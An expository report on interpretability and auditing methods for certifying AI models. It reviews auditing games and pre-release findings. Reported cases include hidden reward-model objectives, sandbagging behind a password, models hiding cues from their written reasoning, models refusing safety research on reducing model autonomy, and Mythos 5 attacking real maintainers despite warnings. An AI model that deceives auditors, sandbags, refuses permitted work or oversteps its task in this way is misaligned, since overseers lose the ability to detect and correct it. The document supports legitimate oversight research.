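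Circuit tracing is well suited to explaining a single incident. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an attribution graph showed the model had worked out its answer before it called the tool, and then gave that answer more weight than the tool's. An assessor could sign a claim about why the model gave that answer to that prompt, but a claim covering thousands of other prompts would need far more graphs than anyone could check by hand.

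### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers usually have an earlier version of a model, from before they trained it to be helpful and safe. An assessor with both sets of weights can run the same prompts through each version and compare the activations, or apply the same probe to both. If a probe for dangerous requests has an AUROC of 0.60 on the earlier version and 0.97 on the finished one, safety training probably created or strengthened the signal the probe detects.

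Comparing a model's internals with those of an earlier version could support a claim about where a property came from. If a safety case relies on training having given the model its intended goal, the comparison would be direct evidence that training changed the model's internals and not just its wording. It also narrows the search for unintended changes, since the assessor can ignore whatever stayed the same. But if the earlier version already had a hidden objective, the comparison might show no difference. The assessor also needs the earlier weights, which developers don't normally release.

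### Putting activations into words

The newest methods use language models to describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives the activation vector for one token, h, and writes a short description. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the vector, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The developers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

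1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always guessed this average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions for three Claude models score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house".

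But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, just as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The verbalizer also invents details. Given a text about Korean history, it named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

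They also used the tool to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test. For each conversation, they generated descriptions for 50 tokens and flagged the conversation if any description suggested a test. The tool flagged 4% of sampled internal coding sessions, which served as a rough error rate. It flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but a 20% rate doesn't mean the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail scenario, the tool flagged fewer conversations than a simple reading of the text did.

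*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that auditors could question: models trained to answer arbitrary questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by about 10%, and that the oracles sometimes confidently gave made-up answers. An oracle might also use the activation to reconstruct the text that the model was reading and then answer from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. In that case, an auditor could have learned as much by reading the conversation.

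Two studies suggest that text inversion isn't the whole explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B about facts it could infer from a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its activations than from the text itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with copies of a model that each had a different secret word, which they could hint at but never say. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy, even though the input text was the same.

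That second experiment matters for certification because the researchers had trained the verbalizer on the original model and used it unchanged on the copies. It would be impractical for an auditor to train a new verbalizer for every customised model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that verbalizers lose little accuracy on lightly retrained models, and studied how to use them for before-and-after comparisons. For now, an assessor could reasonably use these tools to find leads, then confirm each lead with patching, training records or another independent method before putting it in a certificate.

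### Written reasoning as a separate kind of evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An assessor can read it without access to the model's activations. Because the text is model output, an assessor should treat it as behavioural evidence, even though it often looks like a record of the computation.

Researchers assess whether a model's written reasoning is faithful and whether it is monitorable. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the considerations that led to the answer, and monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect the behaviour they are worried about. Reasoning that leaves out some causes of an answer can still be monitorable, as long as it reveals the plans that matter, such as an intention to cheat.

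Researchers measure faithfulness by planting a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In one of their 2026 experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a line of code to its instructions that implied a reward for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was present it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

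To measure monitorability, researchers give a monitor a set of transcripts, some of which contain known misbehaviour, and count how many it classifies correctly. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

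Cooney and colleagues tried the same approach on their secretly trained Qwen models in 2026, with GPT-5.5 Pro as the monitor. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.52 for the deception probe and 0.65 for the best probe they tried. The comparison favours the monitor, though, because the researchers kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the secret belief, and they hadn't told the models to hide anything from someone reading it.

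Training a model against a monitor can make its written reasoning less informative. An assessor would therefore need to know how the developer trained the model, and to measure monitorability again for each new model. The assessor might certify that a named monitor catches at least 90% of planted cases of cheating in M's coding work, with a stated rate of false alarms. If M can do the same work without writing out its reasoning, as some recent models increasingly can, the certificate should cover that case too.

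### A draft standard in six parts

Seth and Sankarapu have written the most concrete proposal for turning such tests into a standard. Their pilot has six parts, illustrated here with a model that should refuse to help with biological weapons.

| Part | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A property that the verifier can decide case by case, in a stated context, on test material it controls | M reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons |
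| Evidence | A probe, a patching result and a before-and-after comparison, alongside ordinary refusal rates | The probe recognises prompts that M should refuse. Disabling certain components makes M stop refusing. The probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training. |
| Floors | Minimum results, fixed before the test | AUROC of at least 0.95; an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations from disabling the components; some increase after safety training |
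| Reproduction | The verifier repeats every test in a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed | The verifier follows the developer's published code and logs any departure from it |
| Compute | A budget fixed in advance | The equivalent of one day on an Nvidia H100 chip |
| Publication | A report whatever the outcome | Reproduced, partly reproduced or not reproduced |

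Several of these rules address conflicts of interest. The verifier or another independent body sets the floors, and the developer and verifier can agree on stricter ones but not looser ones. The compute budget stops the developer from running up costs and the verifier from searching until something looks bad. Compulsory publication prevents a developer from hiding a failure.

Seth and Sankarapu base the AUROC floor of 0.95 on Goldowsky-Dill's range of 0.96 to 0.999. This floor would reject the same kind of probe on Cooney's secretly trained models, where the AUROC was 0.75. But if the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about half of the positive cases when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. A standard would do better to also set a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

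The floor of 1.5 standard deviations also depends on how the verifier samples. Suppose M refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the verifier calculates the standard deviation across repeated samples of 200 prompts. The standard deviation would be about one percentage point, so disabling the components would need to lower the refusal rate by only 1.5 points, to 96.5%. A fall of at least that size would happen by chance in roughly 11% of samples. With 20,000 prompts per sample, a fall of 0.15 points would be enough. The assessor would also want a minimum fall in the refusal rate itself, large enough to show that the components matter. The before-and-after floor is even weaker, since any increase above zero passes.

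Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that the pilot replaces weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They reply that a probe, a patching result and a before-and-after comparison can fail in different ways, so agreement among them means more than any one result. That is a sensible reason to require all three, but they aren't fully independent. If the developer's prompts all contain the same giveaway phrase, the probe could learn to recognise the phrase, patching could find the components that respond to it, and the comparison could show that safety training taught the model to respond to it. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce neat results on these tests without making it safer. If the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they say regulators should ask developers to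 make narrower claims.

They consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today inside secure enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For frontier models with 405 billion or more, they describe full activation patching and before-and-after comparisons that need the earlier weights as aspirational. Current enclaves can't run such large models without prohibitive overhead, and developers have commercial reasons not to hand over the earlier version. Probes also require running the model, so the enclave problem would presumably affect all three kinds of evidence at that scale. Anthropic's use of attribution graphs and verbalizers on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the methods can work on large models, but Anthropic controlled that model. An outside assessor could work on the developer's computers instead, but would then have to trust the developer to supply the right weights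 and not tamper with the results.

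## What audits of model internals have found

To measure how often these tools find a hidden objective, a certifier has to test them on models whose objectives are already known, and nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore run auditing games. One team trains a problem into a model and keeps it secret, a second team investigates the model, and then the first team reveals the answer. The altered models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

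### The first blind game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users were worse off. Reward models score answers automatically during training, and they make mistakes.

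Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. The first used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal doing so. Marks and colleagues kept the other five out of this stage as a test. The model acted on biases that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as 47 separate habits.

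Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams, which had its weights and activations and could search its training data, found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, much as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural attacks. In one attack, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to hide information as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

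Seth and Sankarapu cite this game as evidence for looking inside models. But the losing team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the game can't show which of them made the difference.

### What the training data contributed

Later experiments came closer to separating the two. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could play the same game without human help. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of autoencoder may be little more than a complicated search engine. The auditor notices an active feature, looks up the passages where it is most active, and finds the documents about the study.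 An outside assessor without the training data couldn't do this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences, on the same model. They trained the autoencoder on general text that didn't mention the Oxford study. Its descriptions still referred to reward-model biases, and sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Auditing agents with this tool could find the objective without access to any training data.

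*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives a success rate of 12 to 15% for finding the hidden objective, four to five times that of the baselines. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a hidden objective without the training data, though most attempts failed. The choice of layer also mattered. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its output described individual biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor would have seen the biases but not their cause.

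### AuditBench

One altered model is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

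The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks at or changes internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
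| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated behavioural tester | No | 30.9% |
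| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. The five internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

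In one of the easier models, the agent found the model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because the agent could see features about AI governance and criticism of government and so knew what to ask about. An activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, raised it to 14, but two of the behavioural tools each reached 15.

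An extra tool can make an auditor worse by giving it false leads. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. For example, one model cheated at programming by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's ability, as well as the tools.

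We can apply these rates to the earlier example of a regulator who starts with a 1% estimate that a model has a hidden objective. If every failed attempt counted as a clean result, the best tool would lower the estimate to about 0.4%. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. At that rate, the estimate would fall only to about 0.8%. Even these reductions are generous, because an agent that must always name ten behaviours would never give a clean model a clean result.

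### Clearing innocent models

A certifier has to pass models that have no hidden problem as well as detect those that do. AISI tested both tasks in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). Sandbagging is hiding a capability, for example by deliberately doing badly in a safety test. The red team altered five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to mislead the auditors.

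The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. They classified one model out of five correctly, fewer than guessing would have on average. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

The probes were more useful than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many different tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust the scores. Sparse autoencoders showed some promise after the auditing game, when everyone knew the answers, but this is much weaker evidence than success in a blind test.

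In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, and the final score was still only two out of five. Despite the low score, the method may be useful for certifying capabilities, because a certifier could retrain a copy of every model in this way and measure what it can do without deciding which models were sandbagging.

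The red team tried to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues warn that naturally arising sandbagging could be easier or harder to find, and that detection rates from one team and so few models aren't reliable.

Anthropic got a much better result with models that didn't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does a similar job in real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

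This audit examined only behaviour, and without Bowman it would have caught one saboteur out of three. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, which Petri had usually flagged correctly, but the averages and the overall summary didn't show that evidence. A certificate that reported only average scores could omit the same kind of evidence.

### What audits by AI agents cost

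The AISI game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. Agents are far cheaper. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a complete agent investigation of one unexpected behaviour at $1 to $2. Some of the cheaper models tested produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of that.

Low costs let an auditor repeat an investigation many times. Anthropic's 2025 agent found the reward-model objective in about 13% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But only about three of the 22 reports would be right, and the auditor would have no known answer to check them against. When Anthropic had another agent combine the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. This is a big improvement, but it shows that recognising the right answer is a separate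 problem from finding it.

Agents do better on narrower jobs. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A third writes tests for a behaviour that someone already described, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. Agents could therefore do much of the searching and testing in a certification audit. Specialists would still have to decide which findings were real, and paying for that work is likely to be the main cost.

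### What laboratories found before releasing real models

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of using interpretability before a release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had wrongly classified the user as a non-native English speaker. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An outside reader could check that finding by looking at the data.

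It is much harder to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the tool's readings moved as expected when they changed the conditions. The tool flagged more conversations when they added a direction to the model's activations that should make it more likely to suspect a test, and fewer when they subtracted that direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic also tended to lower the readings. These results are some evidence that the readings track whether the model suspects a test.

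Both findings warrant caution. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version of the tool whose initial training used implausible statements. That version reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal versions, yet 99.3% of its own statements were implausible. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four of the explanations found with the original tool, including the one about translated prompts, and report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If so, researchers might have found those causes with less effort.

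In June 2026, Anthropic included interpretability evidence in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. The card states that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This finding is serious because it makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. Anthropic still released the model, and its announcement described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

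AISI has also tested models before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three released models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). They placed each model in simulated work at an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. They analysed all the models' actions and the Claude models' full written reasoning, but not any model's activations.

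Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, although Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with research that the models described as concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Souly and colleagues call the result "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage, and warn that a model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

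No developer appears to have publicly blocked or delayed a release because of an interpretability finding. The clearest practical result so far is finding the faulty training data. Developers are using these methods to diagnose problems and inform their judgement, but a certificate required for release would need findings that could block the release.

### From planted problems to natural ones

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two models, each with three planted objectives. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers found the features that went with each objective and suppressed them, which reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the relevant answers to none. But they had fitted a separate autoencoder for each objective, using prompts that they knew would bring it out, and a regulator's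 assessor wouldn't know which prompts to use.

The way researchers plant a problem also affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, taught small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method, but success at finding the quirks still varied widely. Quirks mixed into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how a natural problem might arise, were often among the hardest to find.

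Some models learned a quirk from the answers of another model that had been trained directly to have it. Activation oracles identified 41.1% of quirks in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in the models that learned from answers. The best results generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that didn't have the quirk, and an outside assessor may not have access to that version.

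Auditing games can make auditing look too easy, but planting a problem can also damage a model and make it harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had released for such tests. In one set, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score. The logit lens, a simple tool that converts activations into likely words, worked better on altered models that had kept more of their general ability. Because a game can make auditing look either easier or harder than it is, a certifier can't correct for both effects with one standard discount.

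Karvonen and colleagues looked for problems that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent look for unexpected behaviour and its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them that way. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Anyone can repeat an experiment like this, so it provides a right answer even when the problem wasn't planted.

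Next, they tested whether internal tools would help another agent predict the results of such experiments. The agent saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. This held for both models in the main test and for predicting agents from three developers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that activation oracles have not clearly helped auditing agents, and treats getting more out of such tools as an open challenge.

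Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted objective often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is omelettes. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt. The tools described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions made the connection explicit for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

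This experiment doesn't rule out using interpretability to find hidden objectives. A natural hidden objective might also be out of place in the conversation, in which case the tools could find it as they find planted ones. The researchers also excluded activation patching, because changing the model's internals would have come close to running the experiment itself. But the result means that a high score on planted problems can't be assumed to carry over to natural ones. The specimen certificate lists this carry-over as an assumption, and the evidence for it is weak.

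A real, unplanted failure occurred in July 2026 during an AISI cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test, submitting malicious code to their software project and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) analysed the model's actions and written reasoning and reran the episode in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 had often stated that its targets were simulated, but gave poor reasons for that claim.

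The investigators edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, the model usually said correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

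Auditing games mostly test whether someone can discover a secret. In this case the model would state the relevant knowledge when asked, but that knowledge didn't stop the attack. Even a perfect search of Mythos 5 for a hidden objective could have failed to predict the attack.

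## Why results about internals are hard to standardise

A certifier needs consistent verdicts as well as good detection rates. A regulator that sent the same model to two competent assessors would expect the same verdict from both. If verdicts differed, a developer that failed one assessment could pay for another. Researchers have struggled to reach such agreement even on networks far smaller than those behind chatbots.

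### Two explanations of the same network

One such network learns to combine two shuffles of five cards. Given shuffles A and B, it has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 14,400 possible pairs, each with one right answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks of this kind turn each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and pick the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks instead work by elimination. Each neuron sorts the shuffles into batches, such as those that move the first card to third place. If the combined shuffle isn't in the neuron's batch, the neuron raises the scores of all answers outside that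 batch. After enough neurons have done this, the right answer has the highest score.

Both teams had evidence for their explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in the neurons of every network they examined. But the matrix explanation left out how the network carries out the multiplication, and many sets of weights would fit the elimination explanation without giving the right answers. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounts for both patterns and for how the neurons combine, but it held for only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

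Stander and colleagues had also tested their explanation by changing the network's internal values. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that could not have worked by elimination, but the results still suggested that it did. An assessor who relied on such tests could have approved a false explanation.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More careful work might have settled that disagreement sooner, but in other cases there may be no single right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and an interpretability researcher would want to know which version the network had learned.

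One network, with two layers of three neurons, was small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simpler logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. None of the networks they trained had exactly one such explanation. Larger networks had more, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

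Two assessors could name entirely different neurons as the cause of a language model's answer, and each could support the finding with a successful experiment. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across the three models, the replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause this change alone. Yavuz found such alternatives mostly where the model had been less sure of its answer, though he chose the cut-off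 for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

It may not matter if the assessors name different neurons, as long as the neurons do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper also tested its method on small networks built to use two different mechanisms, and the method told them apart.

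A regulator who wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective doesn't much care which neurons an assessor names, because two assessors could disagree about the neurons and still agree that the search found nothing. But if a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises their purpose, the assessors would have to agree on the mechanism, since the verdict depends on it.

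### How the settings change the verdict

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often analysts with the same model and software would file different claims. He used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Anna". He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable components, which altered prompts to use for comparison and how to score the result. He ran 15,840 combinations of these choices, drawing every option from published software.

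More than half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the network that mainly produced the behaviour and roughly how many components took part. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in many components across the early layers, and the next most common placed it in only a few components in the late layers.

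A standard that prescribed only the most influential setting might not solve this. In Mahale's experiment that setting was the scoring metric, and fixing it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing the altered prompts instead left 70.9%. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to a modern chatbot.

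Mahale also tested whether his circuits were interchangeable, as those of Makou and colleagues were, and found that they weren't. Any two circuits usually got similar numbers of examples right, but they agreed on which examples only slightly more often than chance. Makou and colleagues had changed the words in the prompts and kept the method fixed, while Mahale had mostly changed the method. A certifier therefore can't assume that two different-looking circuits are equivalent, and would have to test each one on the other's prompts.

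The choice of metric can reverse a finding. Lan and colleagues imagine a hospital model that labels patients' symptoms as urgent or not. Suppose an assessor patches one component, and the probability of the answer "urgent" rises from 20% to 30% while that of "routine" rises from 20% to 45%, at the expense of other words. The component makes the model more likely to flag a heart attack if the metric is the probability of "urgent". But the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, falls from 0 to about −0.4, so by that metric the component pushes the model towards "routine". In the audit that Lan and colleagues imagine, a study passes every check until the auditors recalculate its results in this way.

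Results also depend on how an assessor disables a component. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. When he instead gave the neurons the values they had taken on other capital-city questions, that preference hardly changed. The neurons had been supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any such question, and he found no evidence that they held information about Paris in particular. An assessor who only set the neurons to zero could easily have reported that they held such information.

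More data would remove some of these disagreements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and found that small changes in the data or settings produce very different circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a method that greatly reduces how much circuits vary between batches of similar prompts. But they also found that a model tends to use different circuits when someone rephrases the question, and a better estimate can't remove that variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits found with one version of a task can work poorly on another. People can phrase a dangerous request in countless ways, so a certificate about the mechanism behind refusals might hold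 only for the phrasings the assessor tried.

Assessors also have to choose how finely to divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent across examples, but also largely the same across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. Assessors would agree more if a standard prescribed large components, but their findings would be less informative.

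### When every explanation fits

An assessor can also start with a proposed explanation and test whether the network follows it, instead of searching for a circuit. The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, the explanation might be that the model stores a yes-or-no value for whether the first person named is also the one who gives the drink. The assessor needs an alignment map, a mathematical function that translates the model's activations into that value. The assessor then copies the value from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

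Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as the assessor likes, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the names task, still scored 100% on it when the map was complicated enough, because the map had in effect learned to do the task.

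Two defences help. The assessor can test the map on names that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy was low, which exposed the false fit. The assessor can also allow only linear maps, which combine activations in weighted sums, as a probe does. Scores from linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely during training.

But nobody has shown that models store everything in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found a non-linear example in small networks but knew of none that affects the behaviour of a large language model. A linear rule is therefore reasonable for now. A standard that adopted it should state that linearity is an assumption, because an assessor following the rule would miss an objective stored another way.

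### Sparse autoencoders and simpler rivals

Assessors using sparse autoencoders don't all get the same dictionary of features, so a standard can't avoid some of these choices by referring to dictionary entries. Lan and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. Many of the larger dictionary's features were also combinations of features from the smaller one, so neither could be treated as a list of the model's basic concepts.

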